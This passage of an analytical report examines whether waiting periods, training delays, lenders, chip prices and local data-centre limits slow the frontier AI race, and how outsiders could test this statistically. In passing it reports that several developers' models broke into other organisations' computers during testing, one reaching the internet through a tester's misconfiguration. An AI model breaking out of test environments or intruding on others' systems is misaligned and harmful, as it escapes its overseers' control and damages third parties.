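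A more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge with this condition gets weaker as rivals get closer, so it fails the growth test whenever escalation means a tighter race.

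Anthropic's delay in November fits such a condition, since its Claude Fable 5.2 then led the main rivals on the Intelligence Index, but a single case can't establish why the company acted. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI is similarly concerned about rivals. Altman and Brockman complain that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, and say that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

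Amodei expects good practices to spread even without a law. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is not worth it, because Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety standards that he considers inadequate. A binding law would avoid this problem among American companies, since none would have to lead in order to influence the others.

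### Would it slow the race enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks that Anthropic's 14-day wait is almost useless. He supposes that rapid self-improvement becomes unstoppable six Claude generations after it starts. Even if all progress halted during each wait, people would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also objects that Amodei would adopt the longer wait only if competitors did the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do, and should preferably stop.

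Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but considers them too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US was serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume at the slowest pace that kept it ahead.

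Amodei calls a pause infeasible, fears that it would favour authoritarian states, and believes that developers can make AI safe without one. But his own aim of gaining a year or two would be hard to achieve. Even by the upper-bound calculation, a 14-day wait would take 26 cycles to gain a year. A 75-day wait would take five cycles, or about 2.7 years if each cycle lasted 120 days before the wait was added. If dangerous systems are only two or three generations away, neither wait would gain the time he wants. The 14-day wait is easier to defend as practice for a longer one, and Lifland also counts this in its favour.

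### Who would control the brake?

Some critics see these proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. The partisan website Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that regulation for companies with large legal departments lets incumbents write the rules and keep others out. Anthropic's motives had attracted suspicion before. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, an earlier proposal for a pause came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Altman has acknowledged the problem too, saying, according to Inc. Russia, that a slowdown must not close the market to competitors or look like collusion between the largest developers.

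How much incumbents would gain depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would not delay a newcomer that was still behind, and would give it time to catch up. Mandatory audits are more likely to favour companies that can easily afford them. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as rejecting two protections that an incumbent might want. Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability for harm.

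Le Pogam also objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would control the officials. The objection overstates the omission, since Lifland quotes Amodei's demand for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. But a good procedure can't guarantee honest or competent officials, and the more a restraint responds to danger, the more it relies on their judgement. Officials can count the days in a waiting period or the chips a company uses for research, though neither number measures how dangerous a model is. A risk ceiling limits the danger itself, but someone has to estimate that danger. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use such estimates to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies and make corruption easier to detect.

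Amodei's legal wait combines the two approaches by setting an initial period in days and letting an agency extend it. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by capping each extension or by requiring the agency to apply the same extension to every developer. Without a regulator, the companies would make the decisions, and Altman warned in September that one person or company could use extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

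## Do money, chips and electricity restrain the race?

A shortage of chips or money could slow AI developers without anyone deciding that they should slow down, unlike a speed limit, which someone has to set and enforce. People call several pressures "brakes" on AI, including physical limits, higher prices, and investors who withdraw support as spending and losses grow.

| Mechanism | Path | Type |
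|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Grid capacity → (+) computing power in use, with no path back | No loop |
| Investors | Spending → (+) debt and losses → (+) cost of raising money → (−) spending | Balancing |
| Price | Developers' effort → (+) demand for chips and power → (+) price → (−) purchases → (+) effort | Balancing |
| New supply | Price → (+) construction → (+) supply → (−) price | Balancing |
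| Reservations | Scarcity → (+) fear of running short → (+) advance orders → (+) scarcity | Reinforcing |

A physical limit, such as the grid connection discussed earlier, fails the trigger and growth tests. The investor and price loops could pass all three tests. But new supply weakens the price loop, and because buyers can reserve supply, a shortage gives them a reason to spend more.

### Nervous lenders

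Debt pays for much of the construction. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), AI-related borrowers issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, issued $279 billion of that, over two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025.

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price shows how worried lenders are. *KI-Schulden* (2026) gives prices for five-year contracts in late November, from which the chance of default can be estimated:

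| Borrower | Yearly cost of insuring $1 million of debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $131,400 | 67% |
| SoftBank | $50,100 | 34% |
| Oracle | $35,600 | 26% |
| Alphabet | $9,370 | 8% |

The last column assumes that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common convention. Insuring CoreWeave's debt costs 13.14% a year, so the hazard rate of default is 0.1314/0.6, or about 0.22 a year. The chance of default within five years is then 1 − e^(−5 × 0.22), or about 67%. The estimates probably overstate the chance of default, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk. The market is also thin. 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) reports a price for CoreWeave as high as 15.34% on the same day.

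The rise in the cost of insuring these companies' debt is clearer than its level. A year earlier, insuring Oracle's debt had cost less than 0.8%, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose by 5.57 percentage points in three months.

CoreWeave rents AI chips to developers and Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, so the lenders' worries affect developers mainly through the price of computing power. CoreWeave's interest bill in the third quarter was $846 million on debts of about $46.9 billion, or roughly 7% a year, while its bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18% in late November. If a company borrows the full price of its chips and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments, each $100 of chips costs it $24.40 a year at 7% and $32.00 at 18%. The interest rate more than doubles, but the company needs to charge only 31% more, because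 most of the total it pays over the five years repays the price of the chips. A developer whose revenue is growing quickly could pay that increase.

The investor loop at least partly passes the trigger test. More borrowing worries lenders, though high interest rates on government debt and the election results described below also pushed up the cost of insurance. The direction test is harder to pass. Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion of new AI-related bonds after 29 October, when the cost of insurance was already near its peak, according to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026). Bank of America expected AI-related borrowing to grow by another 31% in 2027 and to fall only in 2028.

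Lenders might do little to slow construction for a long time and then stop much of it at once. Cabot Wealth's *What the Bond Market Is Telling Us About Leading AI Stocks* notes that the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB− in July, one step above junk. A further cut would force many bond funds to sell Oracle's debt.

### Developers with cash to spare

Developers are better protected than their suppliers. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that the company originally forecast $25 billion for 2026 and burned $8 billion in 2025. Its quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*,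 2026).

Some investors did hesitate. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had reportedly raised about $15 billion of that. However, it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about two and a half years at the rate it expected to burn cash in 2027. Even without new investment, it could continue for much longer than the roughly six months that the earlier illustration allowed for a restraint to take effect. Managers would probably cut spending before the money ran out, but OpenAI was still increasing its spending in late 2026.

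Anthropic had even less reason to worry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It raised about $107 billion more in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. That same month, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's and Oracle's debt reached record highs. Investors were choosing between AI companies rather than abandoning them all.

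### Scarcity brings new supply

The price loop passes the trigger test when developers bid against one another for chips. Whether higher prices slow a developer depends on its budget. If chip prices double, the developer can buy only half as many chips unless investors also double its budget.

In the short run, the number of chips depends on factories that are already running. If buyers take everything those factories make, a higher price changes who gets the chips but not how many are in use, so it holds back poorer developers but does little to slow the industry as a whole.

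Over a longer period, manufacturers respond to high prices by expanding. AI chips, for example, need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Suppose these companies make enough memory for 100,000 AI chips a month, but developers would buy 150,000 at the usual price. The price rises until developers want only 100,000. In response, the manufacturers build capacity for another 80,000, which opens two years later. If demand at the usual price has grown by less than a fifth by then, the shortage becomes a surplus and racing becomes cheaper than before.

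In late 2026, OpenAI faced steeply rising hardware costs, but The Information reported in early December that Nvidia servers were going unsold and rental rates were falling. New supply may have been catching up with demand. The servers might also have gone unsold because buyers couldn't borrow the money to buy them or find the electricity to run them.

### Local limits on data centres

Voters can create a shortage as well. Data centres use electricity and water (+), which leads to complaints about bills and supplies (+). These complaints increase votes for restrictions (+), and restrictions reduce construction (−). This is a local version of the grievance loop, and it doesn't require anyone to fear AI.

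EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) counted 41 ballot questions in ten states on 3 November, including 21 in Ohio. The elections for governor probably mattered more. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* found that nine states now had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. Those states held 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 88.4 of them in Texas, where the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, had paused new grid approvals in August. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium to last until the state passes new laws. Republicans still control the state senate, so disagreement over those laws could prolong the moratorium.

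These figures overstate what developers stand to lose soon. If 158.6 gigawatts is 41% of Cleanview's planned total, that total is about 387 gigawatts. UA.News' *US governors-elect promise to limit data centers* (2026) cites an estimate from the property firm CBRE that builders had 7.5 gigawatts under construction in the eight largest North American markets in the first half of 2026. That was nearly 25% more than a year earlier, but only about 2% of Cleanview's total. Even if the rest of the country was building several times as much, construction had not started on most of the planned capacity, and companies might never have built some of it anyway.

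The governors also promised pauses rather than bans. In Ohio, Amy Acton would let developers build if they paid all their utility costs, employed union labour and brought their own energy. Wealthy companies can afford to meet such conditions and keep building. Anthropic had already pledged in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

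The local loop is therefore credible on the trigger test, since more construction brings more complaints. It passes the direction test only if companies can't move their projects to another state or country. Its growth depends on whether politicians tighten the rules as construction spreads or relax them once developers agree to pay.

### Paying for chips years ahead

A developer that fears a shortage can reserve capacity early, which leaves less for its rivals and gives them a reason to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The deals named in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares, add up to about $800 billion. Of these four large ones, only the SpaceXAI deal is easy to leave:

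| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |

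Tom's Hardware estimates that these four deals and one with Microsoft will cost an average of $103 billion a year at full delivery. Anthropic could cancel SpaceXAI's share, about $37 billion, fairly quickly, but it would still owe about $66 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion over a year at the same pace. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage and can stop at any time, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

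*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this money "bets on speed" and keeps companies from slowing down. The paper is right that Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, but Anthropic owes most of these payments no matter how it uses the chips. The contracts make it costly to leave chips idle or lose customers, but not to move chips from training to serving customers.

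### Can slower training raise profit?

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that slower development can help the company financially, at least for a while. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that served paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. The rest, up to $640 million, paid for free access to Claude. Világgazdaság argues that slower development could therefore make Anthropic more efficient and let it concentrate on earning money from existing models.

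Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating loss for those six months at $693 million. Spending 12% less on computing for research would have erased the loss if Anthropic could have returned the chips. Using those chips to serve customers would have been more profitable. Anthropic took in about $6.84 in revenue for each dollar of computing that served paying customers, and says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Moving 10% of its research computing, or $593 million, to customers could have brought in up to $4.1 billion. The gain would have been smaller if Anthropic had needed to cut prices to find enough new customers, or had paid a share of the revenue to sales partners.

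The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which all computing power is used to serve customers. This would therefore cost much less than leaving data centres idle.

A company that slows down alone may save money at first but later lose customers to better models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from about 147% in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period when its models had lost ground to rivals, notably OpenAI's Astra. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If all leading developers slowed down together, each could save on training without falling behind, so shareholders might prefer a common rule to a promise by one company.

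Extra profit could also speed up the race later. A developer that saves money by training less this year can spend it on more chips next year.

### The share price on 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Its shares closed that day at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. The rise is consistent with shareholders thinking that slower training would raise profit.

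But MSCI, which compiles share indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on the same day. Funds that track an index have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of the company. MSCI had announced the change in advance, so other traders could buy first and then sell to the funds. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen by about 11% on the previous trading day. Nobody can work out the effect of the delay by subtraction without knowing how much of the demand came from index funds and how much from traders anticipating them.

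Other possible causes include speculation about strong November sales and reports of forthcoming Anthropic research on encryption, both of which *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions. Shares in several computer-security companies rose by about 8% to 12% that day, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors could have taken it into account before the shares began trading.

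The rally continued after the index change, and the shares had reached $123.20 by 3 December. But Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* links that rise partly to hopes that another index, the Nasdaq-100, would add them. The delay didn't cause a collapse, though the shares might have risen further without it. Even if the delay had caused the entire rise, that would show only that investors accepted a delay of about six weeks. They might react very differently to a year, particularly if OpenAI and Google kept going.

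### Has any of this slowed a developer?

The clearest effect on a developer comes from the shortage of computing power, which stopped Anthropic from meeting all of its customers' demand. An effect on research is much harder to see. Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much on computing in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier, and most of that went to research and internal use. It might have trained models even faster with unlimited chips, but its research budget grew while some customer demand went unmet.

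Lenders have not visibly slowed any developer. OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of 2026 even as borrowing became more expensive for its suppliers. The pauses on data centres came too late to affect the models of 2026. Anthropic delayed its next training run, but Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment rather than to a shortage of money or chips.

Pressure on a supplier could still reach a developer through their contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay Lambda, a smaller cloud company, about $41.3 billion for access to Nvidia chips. Either company can cancel $34.9 billion of that if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the data centre in time. A nervous lender or a state moratorium could cause that failure, and Anthropic would then lose planned capacity unless it found another supplier.

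## Can public data show that a restraining loop exists?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. That autumn, Anthropic delayed its next training run. This order of events is consistent with a restraining loop in which racing causes accidents and accidents slow developers down, but also with other explanations. Identification means showing that the data support one causal explanation and rule out the others. Outsiders can't yet do this for most of the proposed restraints on the AI race.

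### What outsiders know about Anthropic's delay

Anthropic listed the delay as a business risk in its October prospectus. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Amodei later wrote in an essay that the delay was six weeks or more, from November to January, but he gave no exact dates. It could be as long as 91 days, so outsiders know the planned length only to within a factor of about two.

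Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It still argues that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The legal risk is good evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If chips had arrived late, the company might have had to wait anyway and could truthfully have reported that it spent the time on security.

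The trigger is harder to establish than the delay. Amodei ruled out an incident, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he also ruled out any credible concern that one had occurred. If so, the accidents did not cause the delay directly, though they may have helped raise the standard Anthropic wanted to meet. Within the same few months, the company was also preparing to sell shares, and its own research was speeding up.

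Tech Trenches sees a pattern in the timing, since each of Anthropic's warnings this year has come close to a product launch or a financing event. It admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Such coincidences are common when a company is busy. If a company has 12 launches and financing events a year on random dates, a warning on a random date has about a 40% chance of falling within a week of one.

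### What stays inside the company

METR's report of 5 November shows how misleading the public record can be. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that scores on the company's own index of capability tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

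The acceleration is easier to dispute from released models alone. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue from them that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos. That observer might also have credited that autumn's calls for restraint with keeping progress steady. Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, but the published figures are too coarse to show how much the pause slowed progress.

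METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Publishing evidence that a developer is speeding up could therefore add to the race.

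Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, even with inside access, was very uncertain about its estimate that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR also warned that unusually slow progress in the earlier period may have made the later period look faster.

Companies also choose when to disclose accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May 2026. Google revealed them on 18 September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. If Google had slowed some work in June in response, an analyst using the September date would have placed the response three months before its cause.

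### One correlation, two explanations

Even complete data on each developer's pace might not reveal whether developers react to one another. Let x and y be the changes in two developers' pace in a given month. Suppose each reacts to the other within the month:

x = ky + u

y = kx + v

Here k is the strength of the reaction, and u and v are all the other influences on each developer. If u and v are independent and equally variable, solving the equations gives

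x = (u + kv)/(1 − k²)

y = (v + ku)/(1 − k²)

The correlation between x and y is then 2k/(1 + k²). If k is 0.5, the correlation is 0.8. A simple regression of x on y also gives 0.8. This overstates the true reaction by 60% because y includes B's reaction to A.

The same correlation can arise when the developers ignore each other but feel the same shock, s, such as a new generation of chips or an accident that frightens the whole industry. Then x = s + u and y = s + v, and if the variance of s is four times that of u and of v, the correlation is again 0.8. When all these influences are normally distributed, no amount of data on x and y alone can distinguish the two explanations. But if A slows by 10 units for reasons of its own, B slows by 5 in the first case and not at all in the second.

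A restraint can also work without producing any visible reaction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a race can keep two firms pacing. Neither firm then carries out the threat, so an observer sees only two slow firms that never respond to each other. Firms may either race or pace at the same level of danger, so a switch from one to the other doesn't necessarily mean that the danger has changed.

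### Methods for finding a cause

Social scientists have several ways of getting further than a correlation, and each depends on conditions that the AI race rarely meets.

| Method | What the analyst does | What it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event study | Compares a short period around an event with what was normal before | An exact date and a long record of normal behaviour | Nothing else important happened in the period |
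| Interrupted time series | Extends the trend from before a change and measures the departure from it | Many observations before and after | The old trend would have continued |
| Prediction from rivals' past | Checks whether one rival's past helps to predict the other's present | A long series for every rival | No hidden influence drives both, and neither anticipates the other |
| Natural experiment | Compares those that an accidental change affected with those it missed | A change unrelated to the race | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same path |
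| Process tracing | Follows a decision through documents and interviews | Dated records of what people knew and decided | The surviving records are not too one-sided |

Anthropic's share price rose on 30 November, by about 7% in the morning according to Tech Trenches. An event study confined to the minutes after Amodei published might avoid most of the buying by index funds around the close, but the shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how much they normally moved. Even a perfect estimate would measure expected profit rather than the speed of development.

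METR's comparison resembles an interrupted time series, with October 2025 as the break. It also shows how large an effect would have to be to be noticed. By the earlier upper-bound calculation, a 14-day wait after each model slows growth by about 10%, which would lower METR's estimate from 1.9 to about 1.7. The lower figure is well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so even researchers with inside access could miss the slowdown. A 75-day wait might lower the estimate to about 1.2, which would be easier to detect, although the new estimate would have its own margin of error.

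Prediction from rivals' past is usually called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. The analyst first predicts a developer's pace from its own past, then adds the rival's past and checks whether the prediction improves:

xₜ = a + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + bₘxₜ₋ₘ + c₁yₜ₋₁ + … + cₘyₜ₋ₘ + eₜ

Here m is the number of past months included, and eₜ is the part of x that the equation can't predict. Researchers say that y "Granger-causes" x if the data are inconsistent with all the c coefficients being zero. Dunne and Smith (2010), in *Military Expenditure and Granger Causality*, say that testing for this answers a specific but quite limited question, and that applied researchers often fail to stress the limits. Anticipation can make an effect look like a cause. If developer A hears that B will release a model in March and rushes out its own in February, A's earlier release helps to predict B's,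 even though B's plan caused A to hurry.

The method also needs many months of data. February 2024 to June 2026 spans 29 months, and an analysis that uses the previous six months as inputs can cover only 23 of them. Each equation has 13 coefficients with two developers, but with five it has 31, more than the number of usable months.

Natural experiments avoid some of these problems because who slows down depends on chance rather than on the race. Mistakes by outside testers are close to natural experiments. According to KTVU, a misconfiguration during testing by the security company Irregular let Meta's model onto the internet, and an outside tester's mistake had earlier done much the same with Anthropic's model. An analyst could compare developers affected by such mistakes with those that were not.

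But the developers they missed are rivals, and may change their own pace in response. Suppose an accident slows A by 10 units and its rival B speeds up by 4 to take advantage. The difference between them is 14, although the industry has slowed by only 6. If B also slows by 4, the difference is 6, although the industry has slowed by 14. The comparison therefore fails to measure a restraint on the race when rivals respond to each other.

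### Reading the documents

Process tracing needs only one case, which makes it the most promising method for Anthropic's delay. A document's weight as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to exist if an explanation is true than if it is false. Suppose an investigator gives safety and late hardware each a 50% chance of being the reason for a delay. A public essay crediting safety might have a 90% chance of appearing if safety was the reason and a 60% chance if it was not, because a company can present a delay it couldn't avoid as a choice. The essay would then raise the probability that safety was the reason only from 50% to 60%. An internal order to hold back a run that was ready to start might have a 50% chance of existing if safety was the reason and a 2% chance if it was not. Finding one would raise the probability from 50% to 96%.

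NDTV reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes break-ins during tests and then the pauses in testing and reinforcement learning. This connects a trigger to a response for one of the company's slowdowns. The prospectus gives a purpose for the pretraining delay but no triggering event.

It also casts some doubt on whether the delay was an act of restraint. Mowshowitz understood the prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay and the 14-day wait as steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had already decided on the delay in October. Perhaps its policy changed afterward, or perhaps it did not regard the delay as pacing at the time.

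Leaked documents can reveal more than published ones because they weren't written to impress the public. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and that became public in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei's November outline would let regulators block models much more easily. Tech Trenches treats the private draft as a reliable guide to what the company wants, but a draft meant to pass Congress may contain less than its backers would like.

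Internal company records could settle much of this. A dated training plan would show when the run was due to begin, and a log of which jobs used the new model would show whether anyone broke the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping or publishing such a log. An embedded evaluator could inspect one and report only whether the company had complied, which would avoid giving rivals the roadmap that McCandlish worries about.

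### What happened when researchers tested Richardson's model

Scholars of arms races had much longer records to work with. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending before the First World War as support for his equations. Smith explains that this was weak evidence because spending can also grow exponentially when there are pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that lobbies for contracts, or when both countries fear a third. Some critics argued that domestic pressures, not rivals, explain most armament. AI developers also face a strong internal pressure, since growing revenue pays for more chips whether or not a rival exists.

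Later researchers estimated the equations directly. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) surveys the difficulties, including identification, expectations and whether the relationships stay the same over time. Smith reports that, after decades of work, most surveys have found only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in time-series data. One such survey is *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007). India and Pakistan were among the cases with stronger evidence. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 gave some evidence of a stable action-reaction pattern, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

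*Arms races in the developing world* (2002) applied causality tests to military spending by pairs of potential adversaries. In some pairs the spending seemed to reflect an arms race, but in others each country's spending seemed independent of the other's.

These results don't prove that governments ignore their rivals. Every test of Richardson's idea also depends on how researchers measure arms, how many years they look back and which other influences they include, and a test could fail because of any of these choices. Even the exchange rate they use to compare two budgets can change the result.

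The same freedom makes it easy to find a reaction that isn't there. An analyst of the AI race who had four measures of pace, three groups of developers, three lengths of delay and two ways of removing a trend could run 72 different tests. If no reaction exists and the tests are independent, the analyst can expect three or four significant results at the 5% level, and has a 97.5% chance of at least one. Real tests on the same data overlap, so the chance would differ. Choosing the analysis in advance would be a sensible precaution.

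The comparison with arms races has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. The differences between the two cases strengthen the warning from arms-race research. India and Pakistan had 36 years of published military budgets and a rivalry that nobody doubted, while AI developers sell to customers, keep much of their research secret, and have competed in the present way for only a few years. If AI begins to automate its own development, that could also break an established pattern, as nuclear weapons may have done in South Asia.

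### How many lead changes would be enough?

One simple measure of the race is the time between lead changes, meaning the moments when one developer's released model overtakes another's at the top. Suppose a restraint lengthens this interval by two weeks, which is as much as Anthropic's 14-day wait could add to one of its own development cycles. The number of intervals an analyst needs in each period, before and after the restraint, is about

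n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the change to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the intervals vary by chance. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Assuming a standard deviation of five weeks,

n = 2 × 2.80² × 25/4 = 98

Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes from February 2024 to June 2026, which gives 16 intervals with an average length of about 7.6 weeks.

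| Lengthening to detect | Intervals needed in each period | Time to collect those after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 392 | 65 years |
| 2 weeks | 98 | 18 years |
| 4 weeks | 25 | 5.6 years |
| 6 weeks | 11 | 2.9 years |

Epoch has already collected enough earlier data for only the last row. Six weeks would be an increase of almost 80% in the average interval, and confirming it would take nearly three years. In the earlier illustration, a restraint had only six months to take effect.

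With only 16 intervals in each period, an analyst would have about a 20% chance of detecting a real two-week lengthening, so a negative result would provide almost no evidence about whether the restraint had worked. A positive result would exaggerate the lengthening, because only an estimate of 3.5 weeks or more would reach significance.

The five-week standard deviation is an assumption, and it may be too low. If lead changes occur at random, so that a long wait doesn't make the next one more likely, the standard deviation equals the average interval. Using a standard deviation of 7.6 weeks for both periods raises the requirement from 98 intervals to about 227. A longer interval also wouldn't necessarily mean a slower race, since one developer could be pulling away while all of them speed up. Other public indicators may serve better, but a weekly indicator doesn't supply 52 independent observations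 a year if the developers' plans change only twice in that time.

### Which restraints can outsiders check?

For each restraint, public data would have to show what triggered it, how the developer or government responded, and what rivals did as a result.

| Proposed restraint | Trigger | Response | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a shared disaster | No | No | No |
| Company pauses after accidents | Partly | Partly | No |
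| Government action after accidents | Partly | Yes | For releases only |
| Waiting periods and training delays | No | Only with inside evaluators | No |
| Capability or risk ceilings | Only with shared measurements | Only with inside evaluators | No |
| Increasing difficulty of research | No | No | No |
| Nervous lenders | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chip and power prices | Partly | Partly | Partly |
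| Local limits on data centres | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Fear of a shared disaster is the hardest loop to detect in public data, because it depends entirely on what executives privately believe about the danger and about their rivals. Their speeches are public, but an executive might give the same speech out of fear or to appear responsible. The increasing difficulty of research is almost as hard to detect. METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind it from the published report.

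Public data covers accidents better because some have outside victims who can report them. Outsiders mostly have only the company's own dates for the pauses that follow. Laws and orders are public, and an observer can see whether a release is late, but not whether a rival's training has slowed. Even a well-documented response may have had another cause, as with the laws that were already in progress before July 2026.

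For waiting periods and ceilings, the people who write the rules can also require the evidence. If evaluators recorded when each model finished training and when researchers first used it, anyone who trusted the evaluators could check both the trigger and the response. The effect on rivals would remain unknown until they let evaluators in too.

Public data on companies' finances is better than public data on training. The cost of insuring a company's debt is available daily, and listed companies report their spending every quarter. It is still hard to tell why spending falls, since a company may spend less because lenders are nervous, chips are late or it has fewer customers.

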